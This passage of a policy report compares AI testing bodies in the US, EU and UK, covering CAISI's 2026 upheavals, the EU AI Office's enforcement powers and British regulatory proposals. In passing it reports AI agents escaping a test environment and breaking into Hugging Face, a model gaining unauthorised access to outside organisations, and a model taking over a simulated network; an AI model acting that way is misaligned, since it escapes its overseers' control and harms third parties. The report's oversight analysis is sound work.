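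Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said that people able to test advanced models can easily earn more in private companies, and proposed that experts join government for limited "tours of duty". That would bring in current knowledge, but it would also increase the movement of staff between government testers and the companies they test, which has begun to worry the British Parliament.

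### The events of 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April. The White House removed him four days later, and Chris Fall took over. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article from 9 June republished by Hindustan Times, reports that some officials attributed the removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. The removal is well established, but the motive is uncertain because those officials are unnamed.

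On 5 May NIST announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements allowing CAISI to test their models before release. According to NIST, developers frequently supply models with reduced or no safeguards, which lets testers measure what the models can do without them. The agreements also allowed tests in classified settings.

NIST then took the announcement down. Its list of CAISI news on 4 June does not include the announcement, which is consistent with the press accounts. Unnamed sources told the Journal that White House officials wanted it removed while they completed an executive order. The Commerce Department gave no explanation, according to Transformer. The agreements were not secret, since Microsoft had described its own in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

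President Trump signed the order on 2 June. A letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) sets out its main provisions on testing. The Treasury Secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must build a "classified benchmarking process" to measure the cyber capabilities of advanced models. They also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides when it is appropriate to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

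None of those three officials works for the Commerce Department. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, some administration officials were upset with National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross over his growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national security memo published the same week also left CAISI out of its section on AI threats.

A week after the order, the Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out the order. The center could continue testing and sharing results inside the government. The newspaper again relied on unnamed sources. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working together, but in her published remarks she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

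Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI continue its work alongside the security agencies and, "to the extent possible", publish its research. His letter is evidence of concern in Congress, but it does not independently confirm the halt because he referred to "reports" of the instruction.

Fall resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported on 21 July that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the center as acting director. Raman still held both posts in early November. An acting head who also runs an entire agency has little time to defend one small unit, and defending it would mean arguing with the officials who oversee the rest of his budget.

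The center took its new name after President Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in September. NIST's long-standing topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had that title by 30 September 2026, and the center probably changed its name at about the same time.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the force answers directly to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its four named leaders come from national intelligence, the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of War and the government's personnel office, and none comes from NIST or the Commerce Department.

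On 8 November the Associated Press reported that, according to two unnamed former officials, staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, according to ABC News. The same article calls the center an "independent division" of the Commerce Department, but it has none of the protections that independence suggests. Its director has no secure term, and its host body can be overruled on what appears on its own website.

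### What NIST published after the reported halt

The Associated Press wrote in November that the center had "stopped publishing its research". NIST's pages support only the narrower claim that the center's public assessments of models paused in June, resumed briefly in July and then appear to have stopped. At least one guidance document came out later.

- On 27 June, the latest model evaluation on NIST's list of AI news was the one of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, which NIST had published on 1 May.
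- On 17 July, NIST released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.
- Later in July, CAISI and AISI released a joint evaluation of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.
- By 15 November, NIST's list included a set of practices for preparing for and responding to incidents while training and testing AI. It carried the center's new name, so it dates from the autumn.

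The latest model assessment on the 15 November list is that of Kimi K3. The list is incomplete, since it omits GLM-5.2. But on 24 November the center's page still displayed the GLM-5.2 assessment as news, four months after its release. A busy testing body would normally have had something newer to post.

The GLM-5.2 report illustrates what the public loses when such work stops. Z.ai had claimed that its model ranked between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI downloaded the model, ran it on its own cloud servers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check its setup. It then gave GLM-5.2 and several American models the same tests.

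One of these, PortBench, tests how well a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. CAISI keeps the tasks private so that developers cannot train their models on them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a PortBench score of 41.7 per cent for GLM-5.2, against 60.7 for Opus 4.8 and 78.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, GLM-5.2 came much closer, scoring 75.3 per cent against 87.1 for Opus 4.8 and 81.0 for GPT-5.5. Exposure to public test questions may explain part of this difference, though the two tests also measure different skills. Either way, a buyer who saw only the public scores would have overrated GLM-5.2.

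The report also contained results favourable to the Chinese model. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open model at its release. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried could trick it into following an attacker's instructions hidden in material such as an email. But its safeguards against misuse were uneven. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. These mixed findings are some evidence that the center's promotional task had not distorted its testing.

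NIST released its *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) nine days after completing the work. The text is dated 8 July but quotes Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so someone was still editing it at the end of that period. NIST did not say who had approved publication. Officials may have lifted the halt for a time, exempted Chinese models, or given a narrower instruction than the Journal's sources described.

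An exemption for Chinese models would fit the record, since both July assessments concerned them. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that the two institutes could publish quickly and jointly when they wanted to, since they tested Kimi K3 between its launch on 16 July and the planned release of its files by 27 July.

But the emphasis on Chinese models began well before the halt. On NIST's list of 4 June, DeepSeek is the only developer named in an evaluation published under the CAISI name. The joint tests of American models on that list date from when the center was the AI Safety Institute. Since then, American models have appeared mostly as comparisons in reports on Chinese ones. The center has published detailed findings on the safeguards of GLM-5.2 but no comparable report on an American model, although Americans are much more likely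 to use one.

### Security grounds for secrecy and the critics' answer

The administration has not publicly explained the reported halt in detail, so its reasons have to be inferred from the order and press accounts. Anthropic's Mythos showed that an AI model could carry out serious cyberattacks. In response, Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that security officials should have a larger role in testing. Attackers could learn from a detailed report on such a model which model to use and where it is strongest, and a foreign government could learn how far American testers had got. The NSA knows more than a civilian agency about which of these details an adversary would value.

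This makes a good deal of sense. Budd, who wanted CAISI to keep publishing, accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical and that adversaries might steal American technology or tamper with training data. AISI also withholds parts of its methods. The disagreement is mainly over who decides what to withhold, and whether to withhold whole reports or only the dangerous details.

Budd answered that publishing tests helps other researchers improve their own and warns companies away from insecure Chinese models. The second argument is awkward for the administration, because a blanket halt would have suppressed some of its best evidence for buying American models. It may also explain why the July reports appeared.

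The Federation of American Scientists raises a different problem in a published proposal. Mistakes may go unnoticed if nobody outside the classified process has the expertise to check the tests. The order also gives some organisations the status of "trusted partner" without established criteria for choosing them. Under the proposal, the Department of Defense would appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors of the testing standards, and NIST would publish selection criteria after consulting the NSA and CISA. The tests would stay classified but receive some scrutiny, although still from organisations that depend on federal money.

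Other critics fear that officials will change or tone down findings to please the AI industry, though no one has produced an example. The industry's interests are also less simple than these critics suggest. OpenAI talked with administration officials about preserving CAISI's power and publicly called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of new models. An AI company may well prefer a civilian tester it knows to security officials who might delay its next product. OpenAI's support is therefore some evidence of CAISI's competence, but OpenAI is not a neutral party.

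The GLM-5.2 report weakens the case for withholding whole assessments. It includes scores from tests of how well a model can attack software, among them scores for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release. On a test of progress towards a working attack on part of the Chrome browser, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. CAISI published these figures five weeks after the reported halt, without releasing any attack or explaining how to build one. If the administration could accept that, it could accept a similar summary for most American models. There are still strong security reasons to withhold information about unrepaired flaws, the contents of dangerous biology tests, and anything based on intelligence.

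### The 2027 budget request

The President's budget for 2027 would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million while cutting most of the rest of NIST, its parent agency. According to Gates and Szakal, funding for NIST's laboratory programmes would fall from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. NIST's total funding would fall from about $1.18 billion, excluding projects that members of Congress added, to $854 million. The administration therefore wants more from CAISI, even though it has restricted what CAISI can publish.

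The first purpose Gates and Szakal list for the extra $17 million is to speed up AI innovation, the worldwide adoption of American AI and the country's "technological and marketplace dominance". The second is testing, including work on cyber and biological threats and on the leading Chinese models. They do not say how much should go to each. If most of the money went to testing, the center could roughly double its work. If much of it went to promoting adoption, the center's budget would grow faster than its ability to produce evidence, and its staff would have more reason to avoid embarrassing American companies.

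Congress had not settled the 2027 budget when NIST published these figures on 16 June. The House had proposed $725.4 million for the laboratory programmes, slightly less than the President requested, and the presentation does not give CAISI's share. The Senate had not yet produced its version. The 2027 financial year began in October, but the requested increase had still not been approved in early November, when the Associated Press put the center's allocation at $10 million a year.

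### Bills to give the center a legal basis

The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), sponsored by California Republican Jay Obernolte, would write the center and its responsibilities into law. It would authorize $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to provide the money through a separate appropriation. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in late June, as part of a package of AI bills. In their July coverage, FedScoop and Transformer reported no later formal step.

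The $20 million reflects House rules more than any estimate of need. According to Transformer, those rules prevented the committee from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. Obernolte thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million a year, a figure also in his draft Great American AI Act. FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment for that amount and withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the center needed. Transformer's sources, however, say the ceiling stopped such amendments before anyone formally introduced them. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the larger sum, so the obstacle was not a party dispute.

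The bill would therefore authorize $8 million a year less than Trump has requested. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, told Transformer that the center could then do something similar to its present work, "a little bit better, and a little bit more". That is a fair description, because the bill would double the center's $10 million budget but add only a third to the $15 million total that includes the loan.

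The bill's other main provision is a study of whether the center should leave NIST and either move to another Commerce Department office or become a separate agency within the department. The study would also consider whether the center needs more powers and money. Two unnamed people told Transformer that some members of the committee have discussed moving the center to other departments, including Energy, State and War. Those members worry that the Commerce Department's duty to promote economic growth may conflict with testing for danger.

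A new host would bring its own incentives. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and long experience with classified science, which would help with testing, but it also has commercial ties to AI companies through supercomputing agreements. The Department of War would be a more worrying choice for public evidence, because it uses AI in its own operations and has strong reasons to keep test results secret. NIST has a tradition of publishing its measurement methods, and a move would put that at risk. Transformer did not expect a move soon.

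Congress has considered giving the center a legal basis before. The Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, which Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young introduced with colleagues in April 2024, would have established the AI Safety Institute in law. The Senate commerce committee approved the bill that July, but it lapsed when the congressional term ended in January 2025, and any new version must go through committee and both chambers again. Five months after the bill lapsed, Lutnick replaced the institute with CAISI. If the bill had become law, he could have changed much of the institute's daily work, but only Congress could have repealed its statutory duties.

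### Which events money or a statute would have prevented

A larger budget would have prevented very few of the events of 2026, and a statute would have prevented more only if it contained specific protections. In the table, a "basic statute" names the center and lists its tasks. The AI Security and Innovation Act does roughly this, according to Transformer.

| Event | Larger budget | Basic statute | Provision that would help |
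|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of Burns | No effect | No effect | A fixed term, with stated grounds for dismissal |
| Removal of the May announcement | No effect | No effect | A duty to publish agreements with companies |
| Classified testing led by other agencies | Might have made CAISI harder to bypass | Might have made CAISI harder to bypass | A required role for the center in federal tests of advanced models |
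| Halt to public assessments | No effect | Little effect | A duty to publish, with a limited security exception |
| Fall's resignation | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on why he left |
| New name | No effect | Would have required Congress to change the legal name | None needed |
| Informal reporting to the White House | No effect | Little effect | A duty to send findings directly to Congress |

The publication halt is the clearest case, because a center with $100 million a year would have had to obey the same instruction. A larger budget would have made the halt more harmful, since taxpayers would have paid for more tests that they could not read about. A useful publication duty would give the center a deadline, such as 60 days after a model's release, and allow officials to remove named categories of dangerous detail. If they withheld an entire report, they would have to explain why to the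 relevant committees of Congress. The administration could still keep results from the public, but someone in Congress would know that they existed.

More money and legal status might both have helped CAISI when the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models through export controls. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall was briefed on its technical capabilities. But senior officials and business leaders who had the President's attention fought over the decision, and the tests apparently had little influence. A larger center might have produced stronger evidence sooner. A law could have required the Commerce Department to obtain the center's written assessment before restricting a model, and to explain any decision that contradicted it. Neither change would have forced the President to follow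 the evidence, and neither should, because export restrictions also involve diplomacy and trade.

Informal reporting is the hardest problem to solve by law. Congress can fix an agency's place in the government, but it cannot easily stop a White House official from telephoning the agency's staff. The 2026 spending law already barred the agencies it covered from reorganising their activities except as it allowed, according to Federal Budget IQ. That may be one reason why staff were asked to report informally instead of through a formal transfer, although neither former official is reported to have said so. Requiring the agency to send the same findings to Congress and the White House at the same time would be more practical than banning contact. Officials could still discuss a result with the testers, but would find it much harder to change it unnoticed.

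## The European Union: an evaluator inside the regulator

The European Union's evaluators work within its regulator and have powers that AISI and the American center lack. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), applies the EU's 2024 AI Act to companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from these companies and access to their models for testing, require changes, and impose fines.

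These powers are set by statute, unlike the American center's tasks, so no commissioner can change them alone. The AI Office is not an arm's-length body, however. It can start an evaluation, but only the Commission, which is led by politicians, can request access to the model and decide on any fine.

The office enforces only part of the Act. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that the Commission shares enforcement with the member states. The office's most demanding work concerns models with "systemic risk", which could cause large-scale harm. According to the Arabic news site Arab48, providers of these models must test them, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

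### Structure, staff and money

According to its European Commission page, the office has more than 125 staff, in six units with two advisers. One unit handles AI safety and another regulation and compliance, while others support research and innovation. The office is also supposed to promote an "innovative ecosystem of trustworthy AI". In autumn 2026, for example, it invited European AI companies to present their products to a network of EU-backed innovation hubs. The EU has testing and promotion in separate units of the same office, whereas Britain put them in different bodies.

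Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in a parliamentary reply that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI Safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Her higher figure is probably the newer one, since Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported plans to add 35 people to the 125. It also matches the original plan reported by Kroet (2024), which was to employ 140 people, about 80 of whom the Commission still had to recruit.

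Less than a third of the staff therefore work in the unit whose work is closest to AISI's, while AISI has more than 100 technical staff. The office also has many responsibilities besides testing. Transformer counted well over 100, and a 2026 amendment to the Act added more by putting the office in charge of certain AI products as well as the models behind them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calls the office "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate" and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That would be about four times the present size of the AI Safety unit, although some of those 160 could work in other units.

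The office's setup funding is usually given as €46.5 million, but this figure is unconfirmed and is not an annual budget. The Commission planned to take the money from the Digital Europe Programme, which funds projects in areas such as supercomputing and cybersecurity. Euronews (2024) reported that member states raised questions about this. The office's spending on outside evaluation contracts is also unconfirmed, so staff numbers are a safer basis for comparing it with AISI.

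### How a case would proceed

If the AI Office doubted a company's claim that its new model gives hackers little help, it would probably start by talking to the company. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues the office's "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for when talking is not enough.

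**Information request.** The Commission could then ask for the company's test records and anything else it needed to assess compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply for the company, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

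**Evaluation.** The office could next test the model, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can do this either to check whether the company complies with the Act, when the information the company supplied is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. The office does not have to find the company's answers inadequate before using the second ground.

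The Commission must specify what access it wants and by when. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules, which took effect on 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They allow the Commission to request access to source code, the systems that host the model and the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Testers may receive every level of access that the company's employees have. In the hacking example, they could use the weights to train away the model's refusals before testing it.

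The Commission may also require the company to stop logging the testers' activity where this is necessary to protect the integrity or confidentiality of the test. This power is valuable because it keeps the test questions private and stops the company from working out what the office suspects.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to run the evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through EU procurement rules or directly from its scientific panel. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with one, looking back at least 12 months. The company whose model is being evaluated may object to an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if the expert turns out not to be independent.

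These checks protect the result, but they may also reduce the number of eligible evaluators. Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, and developers hire some of the same people. The rules tell the Commission to consider recent contracts but don't automatically exclude anyone who has had one, so the number of eligible evaluators will depend largely on how strictly the Commission applies them.

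Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require the company to reduce a systemic risk if the test raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission may also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The company can instead offer commitments, and the Commission may make these binding and close the matter. In urgent cases, the Commission may block a model from the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial grounds to believe the company has broken the Act.

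According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure therefore applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph calculates a maximum of more than €9 billion. The official text has the same ceiling for every offence, so a company that shuts out the testers risks as large a fine as one that breaks the Act's safety rules. Christoph gives a lower ceiling for companies that withhold information or access, 1 per cent or €7.5 million, but this does not appear in the official text.

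Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer of up to 50 pages. The company can see the documents that the findings cite, with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can see more of the file. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### What the scientific panel adds

The panel gives people outside the Commission a formal way to start a case. The Commission appointed its 60 members in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most of them work at universities, and they include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair.

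The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for the stricter rules. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons, as the European Commission's *Article 90* page explains. An alert can lead directly to an evaluation, even if the company has answered every information request in full. This would help if, for example, a university researcher found a dangerous ability that the developer had missed.

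The panel's procedures make alerts fairly difficult to issue and easy to close. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), an alert needs the votes of a majority of members, or 31 of the 60. The office then has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to act on it or close it. A panel request for company information needs the support of only 20 members, and the office must explain why if it refuses one. The regulation does not require the office to explain why it closes an alert.

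The rules on pay and publication also favour work the office wants. Members receive a fee for tasks the office requests, but the regulation provides none for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. The panel's opinions and recommendations must appear on a public website unless they would reveal confidential business information, trade secrets or the EU's strategic interests, but this rule does not mention alerts. The Commission could strengthen the panel cheaply by paying for self-initiated work and publishing a short reason whenever the office closes an alert.

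On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission. It also discussed how well people can monitor models and whether AI systems might start improving themselves. The Commission's account of the meeting does not mention an alert.

### The first four months of enforcement

The office sent its first formal information requests in late August 2026, probably on 24 August, the date given in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday.

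Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. These companies were asked for the summaries and for an account of how they comply with EU copyright law.

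Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which raises the question of whether companies had to answer. According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request about an AI product, but risks a fine if it gives a misleading reply. Article 91, which covers general-purpose models, has no such exception and states that the provider "shall supply" the information. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. Read this way, the August requests were binding, though a company could dispute that interpretation in court.

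The requests followed two serious incidents in the summer. In one, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the office made formal requests after it found that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. The subjects Virkkunen listed in October match those of the first August set, so these were probably the same requests.

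By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48. The companies were not named. A request for information is not a finding that a company has broken the law. Arab48 says the replies were about safety and security, but given how many there were, many probably came from the companies asked about copyright.

There is no public sign that the office has yet used Article 92 to demand access to a model, and it may not have been ready to. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying the German technology site Heise, reported in September that the Commission was still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models itself and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about this. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, according to Mätzler.

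The office also does not appear to have published test results for a named model. In October the Commission's digital department published a legal study, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). It interprets part of the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, and gives them a checklist for deciding who is responsible for managing risk. The study helps a company's lawyers, but a hospital choosing a model could not use it to find out what the model can do.

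### Effects observed and effects predicted

Compulsion has already helped the office ask for information, but its effects on testing and publication remain mostly predictions.

| Expected effect | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The office can pursue companies that avoid informal talks | Observed, since more than 30 such companies received formal requests |
| Companies answer formal requests | Observed, but the quality of the answers is unknown |
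| Testers get deeper access than companies would offer freely | Predicted |
| Companies become more guarded | Predicted |
| Publication becomes slower | Predicted, because the lack of results may simply reflect unfinished test facilities |
| Developers make a model safer because of the office's tests | Predicted |

Unlike AISI, the office no longer depends legally on companies' goodwill, but its powers may not reach every model. The Act covers models placed on the EU market, and the summer incidents happened during the companies' own testing. According to Bot Mutiny, legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to those incidents. Virkkunen argues that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The duty to notify the Commission while a very advanced model is still in development gives her argument some support. If she is wrong, a company could keep a model out of Europe and refuse the office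 access to it, much as Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Even if she is right, an American company could face a European order to provide access to a model and an instruction from Washington to withhold it.

The prediction that companies will become guarded is based on the rules for fines. The Commission has five years from an offence to impose a fine, and that period restarts when it requests to test a model or invites the company to the "structured dialogue" that may come before a request. A company's lawyers will therefore treat both as possible steps towards a penalty, and they have good reason to check every answer and stop engineers from volunteering concerns the office has not asked about. An AISI tester can hear the same concerns without building a case against the company.

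The evidence so far does not show that this has happened. Mätzler found the office's approach "very cooperative" before August, but he was describing the regulator rather than the companies. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered after the summer incidents, before the office had made any formal request, were insufficient. The companies may already have been careful because they knew the powers were coming, or companies may leave out awkward details whenever nobody can compel them to disclose them, which would be an argument for having the powers.

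The office can reduce companies' incentive to hide information. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised to place more trust in companies that sign the Code of Practice and to send more information requests to those that do not. Binding commitments also let a company fix a problem without a finding that it broke the law. Both approaches reward cooperation, but they also let the office choose which companies to treat leniently, and outsiders cannot judge how fairly it chooses unless it publishes its reasons.

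Publication will probably be slower than at AISI or the American center, which together released results on Kimi K3 within days of its launch. If the office published a damaging result before a company had answered the preliminary findings, the company could argue that the Commission had prejudged the case. The Commission must also protect business secrets in the file, and its 2026 rules do not require it to publish evaluations. Its record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that cases will start quickly but take a long time to finish. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining similar powers, Christoph writes, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

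The office could limit the delay by treating its two grounds for evaluation differently. A test of whether a company has broken the Act is part of a legal case, and the office has good reason to keep it confidential until the case ends. But the office can investigate a systemic risk without accusing anyone. It could publish a summary of each such investigation by a fixed date, withholding dangerous details and business secrets, and open a separate case if it found a breach. Companies would still know that the results could be used against them, but the public could learn what a model can do without waiting for a legal case to end.

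## Proposals to give evaluators regulatory powers

The EU put its evaluators inside a regulator. Britain and the United States did not, and advocates of AI regulation in those countries disagree about whether AISI and the American center should have regulatory powers. Regulation requires testing each model, deciding how much risk is acceptable and stopping any company that exceeds the limit. ControlAI, a campaign group, would give all three jobs to AISI. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, would keep AISI out of enforcement and protect its independence by law. A Commons committee wants a new regulator that takes technical advice from AISI. In the United States, a draft bill would have the American center license private auditors.

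### AISI as the regulator

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes that AISI issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need a training licence before using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model, a threshold that also appears in the EU's AI Act. To get one, the developer would have to submit plans for reducing risk, including a way to shut the system down. Data centres and cloud providers that can carry out more than 10^17 operations a second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. Companies that build applications on a licensed model would need an application licence, which they would receive automatically unless they significantly increased the model's capabilities.

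The compute threshold would cover some fairly small sites. A data centre that only just reached it would need to run continuously for more than three years to carry out 10^25 operations. A low threshold makes sense because a developer could otherwise split its training between several sites, but AISI would also have to supervise companies that could not train an advanced model on their own.

A new AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of a model or application. Some bans would apply to models of any size, including bans on AI systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape their designated environment or improve other AI systems. The ban on improving other systems would make AISI's start as a regulator difficult. AISI's directors told the Prime Minister in November that AI companies already use their own systems to help build the next ones,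 so AISI would immediately have to act against the companies that now give it access to unreleased models.

ControlAI describes the regulator as independent, but places it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and does not explain who would appoint the board. Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that Burnham had abolished that department and that parts of it had yet to be reassigned. ControlAI also proposes no budget, although AISI would need inspectors and lawyers as well as researchers.

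ControlAI has also drafted an *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would instead give the main powers to the Secretary of State. The minister would prescribe the precautions that developers must take, but would first have to give Parliament an assessment of the dangers and the evidence that the precautions would work, and then review that assessment at least every six months. This requirement would be useful even to people who reject the bill's ban on superintelligence, because AISI's findings would regularly inform a public decision. Individuals who develop superintelligence could go to prison for life, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The highest percentage under the EU's rules for general-purpose models is 3 per cent.

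### An independent institute without enforcement powers

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) appeared when ministers were drafting an AI bill. It recommended that AISI be set up in law as an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not direct day to day. AISI would improve the science of testing, promote common international standards and support outside assessors. It would also report publicly on whether companies complied with any binding rules, but other bodies would enforce them.

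Developers would be responsible for showing that their systems were safe, perhaps by paying private assessors. AISI could still test models when doing so advanced its research. Government departments, regulators and expert bodies would set technical details such as thresholds, because a figure written into an act of Parliament would soon be out of date.

Existing regulators would handle most enforcement in their own fields. Until Parliament decided who should regulate the most advanced models, ministers could use AISI's evidence to impose penalties. The Tony Blair Institute warned that this might politicise enforcement. The risk is real because British ministers also want investment from AI companies and signed an agreement on economic growth with Anthropic in 2025.

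The paper offers two precedents from British government. The National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of health data, has statutory independence from the health department and issues guidance, while a separate body holds the regulatory powers. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body set up in 2018, was supposed to become independent but never did, which the Tony Blair Institute says made it less effective.

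By 2024 the government had allocated £400 million to AISI until the end of the decade and £10 million to help existing regulators deal with AI. A plan that relies on those regulators to act on AISI's findings cannot work well when they receive so much less money. The Tony Blair Institute called for a large increase in their funding. It also wanted the government to explore having industry contribute to the cost of testing.

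Its case for waiting before creating a new regulator has weakened since 2024, because it relied on the view that the advanced systems of the time posed limited cyber and biological risks. That view was reasonable before Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated network. But its case for keeping AISI out of enforcement did not depend on the risks being small.

### A new regulator that AISI advises

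In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposed a "flexible, principles-based regulator" for the development of the most advanced AI. Such a regulator sets the result a company must achieve and leaves it some choice of method, which suits a field where the best safety technique may change within a year.

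Liam Byrne's Commons committee, now called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, has since produced a fuller plan. It took evidence on 13 October 2026 from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then four developers, and finally AISI and senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). It published its first report five weeks later.

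The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls AISI's work "invaluable" but insufficient, because voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI can test a model before release or learn about incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any definition of acceptable risk, any legal power to obtain models for testing, and any power to halt a release.

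The committee proposes dividing the work between three bodies. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide what risks society should accept. AISI would supply technical evidence for those decisions, and a separate statutory regulator would enforce the limits. According to the Society for Computers and Law (SCL), the regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause risky training or testing, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service already in use. A significant change to a model's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

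Of the British plans, this one is the clearest about who makes the political decision. AISI can measure how often a model completes an attack, but no measurement can establish how many successful attacks are too many. The plan's weakness is that each body could blame the others after a failure. AISI could say it had reported the danger, ministers could say the regulator had not acted, and the regulator could say ministers had set a vague limit. The committee wants firms, Parliament and the public to know who sets the limits, on what evidence and how to challenge them, which would make it harder to shift blame.

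The committee also hopes that Britain will become a leading exporter of AI assurance (services that check AI systems). Private testing firms would probably benefit from AISI's methods. But if ministers judged AISI by how much business those firms won abroad, AISI would have a reason to favour tests that are easy to sell.

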